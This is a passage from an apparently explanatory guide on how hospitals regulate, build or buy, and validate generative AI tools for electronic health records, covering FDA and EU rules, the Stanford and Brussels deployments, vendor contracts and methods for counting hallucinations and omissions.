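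The impact assessment compares the modified device with the original. It sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might affect one another, and how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose the antibiotic adviser were an authorised device and its maker wanted to move to a newer version of the same language model. The plan could name that replacement and require a test on 1,000 fixed cases, with no increase in dangerous recommendations and no loss of accuracy in patients with kidney disease. The impact assessment might note that the new version follows guidelines more closely but refuses more dosing questions. Under the plan, the maker could release the new version without another submission, but only if it passed the test.

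The method is harder to use when another company controls the model, because a device maker cannot describe or test an update that the model's developer has not announced. The plan also authorises only the manufacturer to make changes, so it does not allow a hospital to rewrite the device's prompt.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's guidance on AI devices in general came years after a similar paper in 2019.

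**Risk.** The paper rates each software function on two axes. The horizontal axis is what the function does, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, gives its four levels. The examples here are invented:

- Non-directive: the software explains what a high potassium result means.
- Action-directing: it recommends stopping a drug that raises potassium.
- Action-taking under a professional's supervision: it prepares the order to stop the drug and a doctor approves it.
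- Fully autonomous: it stops the drug itself.

The vertical axis shows how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the two axes to the usual calculation of risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, because a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient when there is less oversight. The FDA also suggests that functions for patients may need stronger controls, because people with little medical knowledge are less able to recognise errors (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

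Covington points out that the axes do not determine whether software is a device, and that the FDA has not said how positions on the grid correspond to Classes I to III or how much evidence each would require. For now, a hospital can use the grid alongside its own risk tiers to think about a tool's risk, but not to determine the tool's legal status.

**Competency.** Conventional software testing covers a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA thinks generative AI may have too wide a range of both for this to work, and is considering an approach inspired by how clinicians qualify. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's proposal to test the "final user-facing device", as configured for real use, rather than the foundation model (a general model that other companies build products on) on its own. A developer's exam scores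 for its model would therefore not be enough.

The assessment would have two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking would use reusable tests to measure the device's clinical knowledge, analysis and safety behaviour at one point in time. Clinical confirmation would check for problems that benchmarks miss, such as those caused by the workflow or by how people use the device. The options for this second part are past cases with real patient data, silent running, actors playing patients, clinicians' judgement of the outputs, and prospective studies.

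Lenz thinks this amounts to the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names. She also says the first step is missing, which is how a manufacturer should write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Without those requirements, there is no basis for setting a pass mark. One standard under discussion is performance equal to an "average clinician", but Digital Health Insights finds it unclear how that would fit with legal liability when the device causes harm.

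**Monitoring after marketing.** The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Possible methods include repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of output, and tracking any decline in performance. Current quality rules require new verification when the manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device can drift without any discrete change. Lenz notes that the FDA offered a similar trade in earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

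Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for handling changes range from documenting them in the manufacturer's own quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation before each one. The agency also asks how manufacturers can detect updates to another company's model, whether through contracts or technical controls.

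**Master files.** A device maker may know little about the model it builds on. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusal behaviour, content policies, output formatting and version control among the features the model can affect. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary, confidential master file that the model's developer would send directly to the agency. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its submission without seeing the contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, compared this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA its formula without revealing it to the drug company.

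The files would help FDA reviewers more than hospitals, which would not see them either. Developers could also decline to take part. The paper separately discusses whether agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps) need extra controls, but it does not propose separate rules for them.

### Disagreements in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some commenters, including business and telehealth groups, supported the two axes themselves, but commenters disagreed about how to use them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the axes should guide risk management and evidence but should not become a new classification system. The Chamber, a business federation, fears that a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a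 device could produce a large difference in requirements, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries. It also finds the line between non-directive and action-directing software unclear. That objection seems right, because most doctors would read a summary with "potassium 6.1, still taking spironolactone" at the top as a prompt to stop the drug, even though the summary makes no recommendation.

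The Chamber also opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default. It would consider the whole path from output to clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. This approach works for a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment, but it is less reassuring for one that tells patients to change a dose tonight. The Chamber itself makes this distinction.

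Another dispute is over what a device should be compared with. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the American Telemedicine Association's advocacy arm wants the FDA to compare it with the care a patient would realistically get without it. In a rural area, that may be a six-month wait or no care at all, so a tool somewhat worse than a good doctor could still help. But the same reasoning justifies a lower standard wherever care is scarce, and a device authorised on that basis could later replace doctors in places that have them.

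The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests human-like, general ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

For hospitals, the most important disagreement is over responsibility. Provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices because they consider the makers best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The same division appeared in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices in use. MedTech Dive found that patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, while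 device companies opposed new requirements. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to consider what rural and safety-net hospitals can afford, according to 24x7.

Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital can do the monitoring alone. The manufacturer can compare results across hundreds of hospitals, but only the hospital sees local changes such as redesigned note templates.

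### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from intended purpose but has no equivalent of the four US criteria. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in Class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Software that recommends treatment and is exempt from US device rules because the doctor can check its reasoning would probably need this assessment in the EU.

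The AI Act treats a medical device that contains AI as high-risk if it needs such an independent assessment. The Act originally applied the high-risk duties to these products from August 2027, but amendments negotiated in 2026 postponed this to August 2028. Under either timetable, the Medical Device Regulation is the main law governing these products today. Once the high-risk duties apply, hospitals will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs.

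In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the general device regulations to AI, since there is no separate AI statute. The rules for note-drafting software are stricter than in the United States. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, simple transcription is unlikely to be a device, but summarisation by generative AI probably is. The same product could therefore be unregulated in the United States but need MHRA registration before an English hospital uses it. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that officials from both agencies told a conference they are working on frameworks better suited to generative AI, so the British rules may change.

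### Manufacturers' duties, hospitals' duties and tools built in-house

A US manufacturer registers its business, lists the device and obtains any authorisation it needs before sale. It runs a quality system, investigates complaints, reports deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, and corrects or recalls faulty devices. The manufacturer keeps these duties even when its device uses another company's language model.

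A US hospital has fewer duties under device law. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must report this to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. These duties don't apply to a language model that is not a device, so the hospital needs its own way of recording harm from such tools and a contract that obliges the vendor to respond. Whether or not the model is a device, the hospital is responsible for choosing a suitable tool, training staff and supervising its use.

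The US position on tools that hospitals build themselves is less settled. FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners from registration when they make or alter devices solely for their own practice, but the exemption does not mention hospitals. RAPS reported that panel members at an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI debated whether manufacturers or health systems were responsible, and that some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. A hospital that builds a treatment adviser should therefore get legal advice before using it on patients. If it supplies the tool to other hospitals, it looks much more like a manufacturer.

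Altering a purchased device can have the same effect. Under US rules, a "remanufacturer" is anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. If the invented hospital bought a regulated summariser and edited its prompt to recommend drug doses, it could take on a manufacturer's duties for a use the vendor never tested. Changing the font would not have that effect, but many prompt edits fall between these two cases, so the contract should state which settings the hospital may change.

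EU law is more explicit. A health institution may make a device for its own patients without the usual certification, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs at the appropriate level of performance. The device must meet the general safety requirements, and the institution must run a suitable quality system, document the device, review experience from its use and not transfer it to another legal entity. A hospital that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market generally takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

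## Development: building or buying the system around the model

Most hospitals start development with a model that another organisation has trained. They then build or buy the software around it, configure that software and try it out until the results justify a formal test. Hospitals have to test the software as carefully as the model, because some errors happen when data never reaches the model.

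### How Stanford connected models to the record

SecureGPT, Stanford's earlier web application, had no connection to the EHR. Users had to copy and paste text from the chart, which limited its use on long records. ChatEHR collects the data itself, fits them to the prompt and chooses a model, functions that Shah and colleagues call data orchestration, context management and model routing. It can select data by type, date, encounter type and location. The chat window and the fixed tasks share all three functions, so Stanford doesn't have to rebuild data access for each new tool.

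Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), written by the engineers, describes several attempts to get current data. They first used the EHR's reporting database, which updates only overnight, so a doctor asking in the afternoon would have missed that morning's blood results. They then added live messages from other hospital systems, but reconciling the two sources was too complex to maintain. They settled on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging health records. The engineers describe response times as "sub-second", but Stanford's usage logs show much longer waits. The shorter figure may refer to one component, so the logs are the better guide for a hospital planning a similar system.

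Every request to a model passes through a gateway that Stanford hosts itself. The gateway handles authorisation, logging and monitoring for all the developers' models, so the team can swap one model for another without rebuilding the connection to the EHR.

### Getting the right data to the model

Where the hospital hosts the model affects how the system can fail. A cloud service may have an outage or withdraw the model, while a local server may be too slow. At the Belgian hospital that runs its own model, one physician complained that it had not responded after three minutes.

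Access to records often fails because one category of data is missing. The same hospital's system left out some pathology results because the FHIR service had not indexed them correctly.

The next step is to select data for the context window, usually by date. Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EHR-MCP* at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, using eight past patients and six tasks and running each prompt ten times. The model, GPT-4.1, called preset search tools but sometimes had to choose the dates itself. When asked for the white-cell count closest to the start of treatment, it sometimes requested so long a period that the results exceeded the record limit, and sometimes requested only the day treatment started and missed the relevant test. A discharge tool can avoid this problem by having the software, not the model, set the dates from the admission record.

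Retrieval narrows the material further. One common method converts passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds the passages closest to the question. Masayoshi and colleagues write that this works for notes but is less suitable for laboratory values, because the conversion often loses magnitudes and units. A search for "high potassium" may therefore return a normal result. Exact database queries are safer for numbers, although the model can still misread the results. When asked for blood cultures, the Keio model sometimes included cultures from other specimens.

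### Prompts, output format and citations

Prompts often include an example of the desired answer, and the model may copy it. When antibiotic data were unavailable at Keio, GPT-4.1 reported that the patient had received ceftriaxone and vancomycin, the two drugs in the prompt's example. Masayoshi and colleagues think explicit instructions for handling missing data would make this less likely, but doubt that anyone can foresee every such failure. The software could also check that the search for data succeeded before calling the model. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but a better one would still need to receive the data to report it correctly.

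The Keio software forced every answer into a fixed structure, and all of them followed it, including the one with the invented antibiotics. Checking the format therefore can't replace checking the facts.

Specific citations help doctors check a summary against the record. The Belgian system lists the documents it consulted and opens them inside the EHR, but if it lists ten documents under a long summary, the doctor has to work out which one supports a given sentence. Stanford plans to link each extracted fact to its exact place in the record. Even then, someone has to confirm that the linked passage supports the claim.

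### Access rights, logs and version records

The system should show users only what they could already open in the EHR. The Belgian hospital does this with SMART on FHIR, a protocol in which the EHR issues a temporary access token limited to the selected patient and the user's role. The usual mistake is to give the software one shared account with wide access. A user's question could then bring up a psychiatric note that the EHR hides from that user.

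Outsiders may also try to extract patient data through the connection by manipulating prompts. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written by a coalition of US healthcare organisations and suppliers, lists this among the threats to EHR integrations and recommends looking for such weaknesses before the system goes live. A security review like Duke's can do this.

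Logs need to include the intermediate steps as well as the question and the answer. The Keio researchers kept the prompt, the search tool, the dates requested, the data returned and the final output, which let them tell a bad search from a misread result. If a discharge summary leaves out a stopped drug, a hospital without these intermediate records can't tell whether the model missed the relevant note or never received it. Full logs contain patient data, so the hospital also has to restrict who can read them.

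A version record should link each answer to the exact model, prompt and search settings that produced it, because changing the prompt or search settings can alter the answers as much as a new model can. If someone rewords a prompt without recording the change and complaints then rise, the team may not know what to restore.

### Stanford's two pilots in 2024

Stanford ran two early pilots between February and October 2024. Two-thirds of the pre-visit summaries were usable, but only one-eighth of the nursing shift summaries were. The pre-visit pilot came first and ran for six weeks in an ear, nose and throat clinic. The software used a year of notes to summarise 29 patients' symptoms, medications, imaging results and referral reasons for three physicians.

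The second one drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses from medications, measurements and flowsheets (the tables in which nurses chart repeated observations). The team wrote the prompt by defining an ideal note for patients with acute chest pain. Six nurses judged the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and possible harm.

Shah and colleagues concluded that both tasks needed custom data retrieval, including live access and several types of data. They also learned that clinical experts should refine the prompts while working with the output, and that the output has to appear where staff already work.

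The pilots were too small to show that pre-visit summaries are easier in general. Still, a shift summary depends on mostly numerical data that change by the hour, while a referral usually comes with letters in which another doctor has already described the patient's history. A design that works for one kind of summary may not work for another.

### A Belgian hospital that runs its own model

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes the system at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The hospital wanted to keep patient data on site and to customise and validate its own tools. It chose Qwen3-235B, a model that organisations can download and run themselves, and runs it on a $400,000 server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. The hospital also uses the server for clinical coding, model training and research. The developers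 estimate that smaller models could handle many search and summary tasks on hardware costing less than $50,000.

The assistant opens inside the Epic EHR. For each question, the software first adds basic facts such as the patient's age, allergies, chronic conditions and medications, with the date each clinical item was recorded. It then adds up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, with a limit of 50,000 characters (about 8,000 English words). It also adds the ten most recent discharge letters, consultations and imaging reports from the regional health network. It can search local procedures and a selection of medical literature. The model writes the literature query and picks three documents from the results.

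The developers limited the outside documents to ten, assuming that discharge letters contain everything a clinician needs to understand the patient's history. This assumption is weak because these letters are hard to write well. If a letter leaves out a past treatment, an assistant that relies on that letter will leave out the treatment too.

The hospital completed a data protection assessment and notified the Belgian medicines agency that it was using an in-house medical device, equivalent to Class IIa. Physicians from several specialties helped design and test the system. Some of these physicians try each new model on real cases before it reaches everyone.

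The month-long pilot involved 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. They held 482 conversations with the assistant, of which about 30% were for summaries, 29% for finding specific information, 25% for possible diagnoses and 15% for writing notes. In the first week, the launch icon was missing for some patients and the software sometimes failed to retrieve documents. Five physicians stopped using the assistant after trying it.

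The study reports that 18 physicians (64%) used the assistant daily and that active physicians averaged 2.32 conversations a day. But at that rate, 18 physicians would have held almost 900 conversations on working days alone. "Daily" therefore can't mean every working day, and the average probably counts only days on which a physician used the assistant.

Physicians rated 47 answers, 25 of them positively. They reported one hallucination, a statement that the team was considering palliative care. This was not in the record, although the physician said it was true. Another physician rated an answer positively but commented that it had misreported an eye operation, so a positive rating does not always mean the answer was correct.

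The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, about 14.5 each. Just over half used it at least once a week after their first try. Requests for clinical decision support fell to 11% of conversations, or 1,643. Users rated fewer than 1% of the answers.

The study shows that a hospital can run such a system itself and that many staff will keep using it. It did not measure time saved or effects on patients, so it can't show whether the assistant was worth the money.

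### Building compared with buying

Shah and colleagues, who built ChatEHR, argue for building rather than buying. They say that Stanford can use models from any developer and apply them to any part of the record with its own system, while Epic sells separate functions for separate tasks and roles. A pathologist, for example, can't use Epic's shift summary for nurses to review a chart before reading a slide. The team reported the chat window's model fees but not the cost of the staff who developed the system, which took 18 months and involved the whole IT department.

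The costs also continue after launch. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer has found that clinical AI costs far more to maintain than expected. A hospital that builds its own system has to keep the engineers who understand it, or nobody will be able to change the software safely.

Buying spreads those costs across many customers, and the choice of products is growing. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare now connects to Epic, so a hospital may no longer have to build its own chat interface (Bruce, 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*). But a bought tool can quickly become redundant. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes health systems dropping AI products because patients ignored them or Epic had made them unnecessary. A short contract is therefore worth paying extra for when the EHR vendor is likely to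 offer the same function soon.

Stanford is also working on a compromise in which outside vendors run their tools on its platform. The tools would use the hospital's existing data connections, models and tests, and identifiable patient data would stay inside Stanford's systems.

For most hospitals without a software team, buying is the realistic choice for common tasks. Building makes more sense when the task depends on local rules that no vendor's product covers, such as which patients a hospital can accept by transfer. The invented 400-bed hospital has no software team, so it buys the discharge tool from its EHR vendor. It still has to configure the tool and test it on its own patients.

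### What the contract must secure

The hospital has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract. The *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* from the law firm Epstein Becker Green warns that most AI vendors disclaim any warranty that outputs are accurate. The hospital therefore needs evidence and practical rights instead of a guarantee. The notice periods and deadlines in this table come from the Health Sector Coordinating Council; the log contents are a suggestion based on the failures described above.

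| Term | What to require | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test evidence | Results for the intended task, a description of the test patients, known limits and the name of the underlying model | Good average results hide poor performance on patients like the hospital's own |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for planned updates, with release notes, and 72 hours for security patches | The hospital's test results describe a version that is no longer in use |
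| Access to logs | Prompts, data supplied, outputs and version numbers, in a form the hospital can export | Nobody can trace the cause of an error |
| Right to test | A test environment, the right to delay or refuse an update, and a way back to the previous version | Patients' care becomes the first test of the update |
| Exit terms | 12 to 18 months' notice before the product ends, data returned within 30 days in a usable format, and proof that the vendor has destroyed its copies | The hospital loses records or has no time to find a replacement |

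Even if a hospital has the right to refuse an update, the vendor can't keep the old version of the model running once its developer withdraws it. The contract should therefore cover changes by the vendor's own suppliers and let the hospital switch the tool off without penalty.

Hospitals should also read the council's sample wording critically. One clause requires the vendor's written approval before a tool moves from pilot to full use, but the hospital should make that decision. Another makes performance benchmarks confidential, which could stop a hospital from warning others about poor results. The guide does say contracts must not restrict safety reports to regulators.

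Several publications suggest what test evidence to request from vendors. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) suggests asking whether the vendor validated the tool on the hospital's own patient population. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* recommends, based on interviews with potential users, that vendors describe the final test data as well as the training data. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, cites Ontario's advice to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since healthcare is usually one.

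Hospital leaders increasingly expect vendors to share the work after launch. In Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), Jennifer McCaney, UCLA Health's chief innovation officer, points out that vendors update AI features on their own schedule and no health system can monitor them all. She predicts that hospitals will choose partners partly by who monitors the products for them. According to Forrester's *HIMSS26*, a consultancy's account of a health technology conference, leaders also want clearer accountability in contracts, the ability to audit vendors and ways to enforce the terms, but few vendors spell these out. A promise to monitor is hard to enforce unless the contract specifies what the vendor will measure, how often it will report and what happens if results fall.

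### Making the reference set

The team needs to define a correct answer before it can improve the system, so it assembles the reference set during development. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* points out that public test sets don't fully represent the complexity of real clinical notes. For each fixed task, Stanford stores the patient's identifier, the dates covered, the record used, the prompt and an answer that clinicians have agreed on.

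The hypothetical hospital could start with 360 past discharges. A random sample would contain mostly simple cases, so the team would add long stays, transfers between wards and patients whose medicines changed several times. It would also include records with missing information, where the right answer is that the record gives no reason for stopping a drug. These cases belong in the set because a model can make up information, as the Keio model did with antibiotics.

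Each case needs a copy of the record as it stood when the doctor would have requested the draft. It must exclude later results and the discharge summary the doctor wrote at the time, which the model could otherwise reproduce. Two clinicians then independently list the facts that a safe summary must contain, and a third settles disagreements. The validation stage uses these lists to score the drafts.

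Before anyone writes a prompt, the team assigns 60 cases to prompt development and locks away the other 300 for the formal test. If it used the same cases for both, it would reword the prompts until those cases came out right, and the score would no longer predict how well the tool would do on new patients.

Choosing the best-scoring prompt can inflate its score even if no one has reworded any of the prompts. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 50 cases, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 88% by luck. Real prompts tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The ChatEHR team chose its system prompt by comparing prompts on only ten patients' records, so the chosen prompt's score there would have been a poor estimate of its accuracy. The team measured errors separately,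 in 447 summaries from pilot users' conversations.

The team should divide the cases by patient, because notes from two admissions of the same person often repeat whole paragraphs. Any case used as an example in a prompt belongs with the development cases. The vendor shouldn't see the locked test cases, since its engineers could tune the product to them. If the team changes the prompt to fix failures in the locked set, those cases become development cases, and the team needs new ones for the next test.

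## Validation before patients are affected

The invented hospital now has a configured discharge tool and 300 locked test cases. Before any doctor receives a draft for a current patient, the hospital has to find out how often the tool makes mistakes and how serious they are. It starts with published benchmarks, which are cheap but differ greatly from the work on its own wards, and finishes with live records. A bad result at any stage can end the project before the hospital pays for the next test.

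The team writes down its pass marks before testing starts. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, recommend setting them according to the clinical risk of each use rather than using one universal number. The writers, nearly all Google employees, also want separate results for accuracy, safety and usefulness. For example, a discharge summary can be accurate but of little use to a family doctor who can't find the medication changes in it.

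The team also keeps the model, prompt and settings the same throughout validation. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing a locked version. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the combined results don't describe either version.

### Public benchmarks and MedHELM

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring the answers. The best-known medical ones consist of exam questions, on which leading models score close to 100%. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) lists the assumptions behind such a test: the question contains all the necessary information, the model answers once, and its answer is the final decision. On a ward, clinicians gather information bit by bit and make the decision themselves.

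MedHELM is a broader collection, based on the work health systems do. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes how 29 clinicians from 14 specialties reviewed a list of tasks, which grew to 121 in 22 subcategories. The subcategories fall under five headings: decision support, clinical notes, communication with patients, research and administration. The collection has 37 benchmarks, at least one for each subcategory. Its developers keep 14 of the datasets private, partly so that nobody can train a model on them.

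Nine models, all since superseded, scored between 0.74 and 0.85 on clinical notes but only between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration. A model's ranking on general benchmarks was a poor predictor of its ranking on these tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from the 86th percentile on general benchmarks to the 44th on these tasks.

A hospital's data scientists can install the software and run a small evaluation themselves, using the instructions in *MedHELM*, a guide from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Running the full set of benchmarks cost between $805 and $1,850 per model in 2025, which makes it a cheap way to shorten a list of candidate models. The set includes a benchmark for discharge summaries. But 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, even though the average subcategory contains five or six tasks.

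Benchmarks cover even less of what clinicians do with a chat interface. Stanford used early MedHELM results to choose models for ChatEHR. When Shah and colleagues later categorized what clinicians had typed into ChatEHR, only ten of the 20 most common tasks matched any of MedHELM's 121 tasks. They conclude that no set of benchmarks can anticipate every use of such a system.

### Benchmark scores and acceptance by users

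Most benchmarks measure whether an answer is correct, but users may still reject a correct answer because it is too long or omits information that matters in their specialty. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) examined user ratings of a language model system inside the EHR of an academic medical centre. The study did not compare those ratings with benchmark scores, so the size of any mismatch is unknown. Its results suggest why a single score per model would predict user acceptance poorly.

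Over 19 weeks, users rejected 168 of the 427 rated answers in the analysis. Acceptance depended heavily on who was asking. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers and nurse practitioners one of 40. Physicians complained of false statements and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. Unell and colleagues think that nurse practitioners may need only a general summary. The nurse practitioners may also have noticed fewer errors, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether they did.

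The researchers then tried to predict rejection before the system had answered. Using only the question, a simple statistical model scored 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the user's profession, the department and the name of the language model raised the score to 0.72. GPT-4.1, given the same information, predicted the rating correctly 55% of the time, whereas always predicting acceptance would have been correct 61% of the time.

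Users rated only 1.6% of all interactions, and residents, who used the system often, seldom rated it. The ratings may therefore not reflect the views of users who rarely or never gave them. A hospital can at least include every group that will use the tool among its test reviewers. For discharge summaries, the reviewers would include surgeons, physicians and some of the family doctors who will read the summaries.

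### Counting unsupported claims

The next test uses the hospital's own reference set. The tool drafts a summary for each of the 300 locked cases, and the team checks each draft against the patient's record. The usual method has four steps:

1. Split the draft into single facts. A sentence with three facts in it becomes three claims.
2. Search the record for passages that bear on each claim.
3. Label each claim as supported, absent from the record (a hallucination) or contradicted by it (an inaccuracy).
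4. Divide the number of absent and contradicted claims by the total number of claims.

Here is an invented draft: "The patient came in with pneumonia and received intravenous ceftriaxone for five days. The team stopped spironolactone because potassium reached 6.1. The patient went home on day six, with a respiratory clinic appointment in six weeks."

| Claim | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
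| The patient came in with pneumonia | Admission note and chest X-ray report | Supported |
| The patient received intravenous ceftriaxone | Medication chart | Supported |
| Ceftriaxone lasted five days | Three days, then tablets | Contradicted |
| Potassium reached 6.1 | Laboratory result from day two | Supported |
| The team stopped spironolactone | Order from day two | Supported |
| High potassium was the reason | No reason in any note | Absent |
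| The patient went home on day six | Discharge order | Supported |
| The patient has a clinic appointment in six weeks | No appointment or referral | Absent |

Three of the eight claims are unsupported, a rate of 37.5%. Two are hallucinations and one is an inaccuracy. Counting the reason for stopping spironolactone as unsupported is debatable, because the drug raises potassium and most doctors would make the same inference. Under Stanford's instructions for checking ChatEHR, a fact is unsupported if the reader needs outside knowledge to infer it. A hospital may prefer a looser rule, but it has to choose its rule before scoring begins.

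Stanford automated the work with a method adapted from VeriFact, a research tool, and used it to produce ChatEHR's error counts. The software cuts the summary and the record into overlapping passages of 500 characters. For each summary passage, it finds up to 200 record passages with the closest meaning, and a language model checks whether they support every relevant fact. A second prompt classifies each failure as a hallucination or an inaccuracy and rates the worst harm the unedited summary could cause, from no harm to death.

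A true claim looks like a hallucination if the search misses the relevant passage, and a false claim looks supported if the search finds an old note listing a blood thinner that a doctor has since stopped. The labelling rules should therefore specify which entry counts when two disagree. The record itself may also be wrong, and a claim that repeats its mistake will pass.

The rate of unsupported claims counts a wrong clinic date the same as a wrong dose, so the team records severity separately. The team should also report the number of unsupported claims per summary, because a longer summary with the same rate contains more errors for the doctor to find.

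### Counting omissions

Suppose the same patient had a CT scan that showed a small lung nodule, and the radiologist advised repeating the scan in three months. If the draft leaves this out, its unsupported-claim rate is still 37.5%, because the method checks only what the draft contains. A draft that said only "The patient came in with pneumonia" would have a rate of 0%, the best possible score.

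The team counts omissions by checking the draft against the list of essential facts that clinicians made for each case in the reference set. This case has six: the pneumonia, the ceftriaxone, the high potassium, the stopped spironolactone, a repeat blood test within a week, and the nodule. The draft includes the first four, so its fact recall is 67%, but it omits the two that the family doctor needs to act on.

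Omissions can be much more common than inventions. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients. Even the best combination of model and search method missed 22% of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of 50 answers, only 0.8% of the facts the models gave were unfaithful to the record. The questions were ones a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, so the proportions may differ for discharge summaries.

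Part of the shortfall came from the reference answers. Clinicians can reasonably differ about what belongs in an answer, and Cahoon and colleagues found that comparing a model with only one reference answer makes it look worse than it is. The hospital's list should therefore be short and include only facts whose absence could change what the next clinician does.

### Scoring by clinicians

Clinicians use a rubric to judge whether a summary is clear and whether an error is dangerous, because counts of claims and omissions don't show either. In the MedHELM study, 20 clinicians rated 56 outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rubric's wording matters because a criterion such as "complete" leaves much more to the rater's taste than "states that the team stopped spironolactone".

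Under the project plan, the tool cannot enter a pilot if its drafts contain more serious errors than summaries doctors write unaided for the same cases. Two clinicians therefore each score both documents for all 300 cases. They aren't told which document the tool drafted, though they will sometimes guess from the style. At 15 minutes per document and $120 an hour, the scoring takes 300 hours and costs $36,000.

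The comparison depends only on cases where exactly one of the two documents has a serious error. Suppose that document is the draft in eight cases and the doctor's summary in three. If the two were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time. This is weak evidence that the drafts are worse, but under the hospital's rule the tool still does not go on to a pilot. For a high-risk use, it is reasonable to require evidence of safety before a pilot begins.

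### Checking a model used as judge

Because scoring by clinicians is expensive, many teams use a second language model as the judge. It can score thousands of drafts overnight, but its scores mean little until the team has compared them with clinicians' scores on the same drafts.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk to patients, describes a comparison between clinicians' scores and those of model judges. Eight clinicians scored 75 conversations, chosen to cover every level of quality and include many very good and very bad ones. The software hid the judges' scores and the names of the models. The clinicians had three rounds of practice beforehand, and after each round the team analysed their disagreements with one another and with the model judges. Discussing the judges' scores during practice could influence how clinicians score, so a hospital would do better to discuss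 only the clinicians' own scores in training.

Simple agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose clinicians find serious errors in ten of 100 drafts. A judge that never reports an error agrees with them on 90 drafts and is worthless. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

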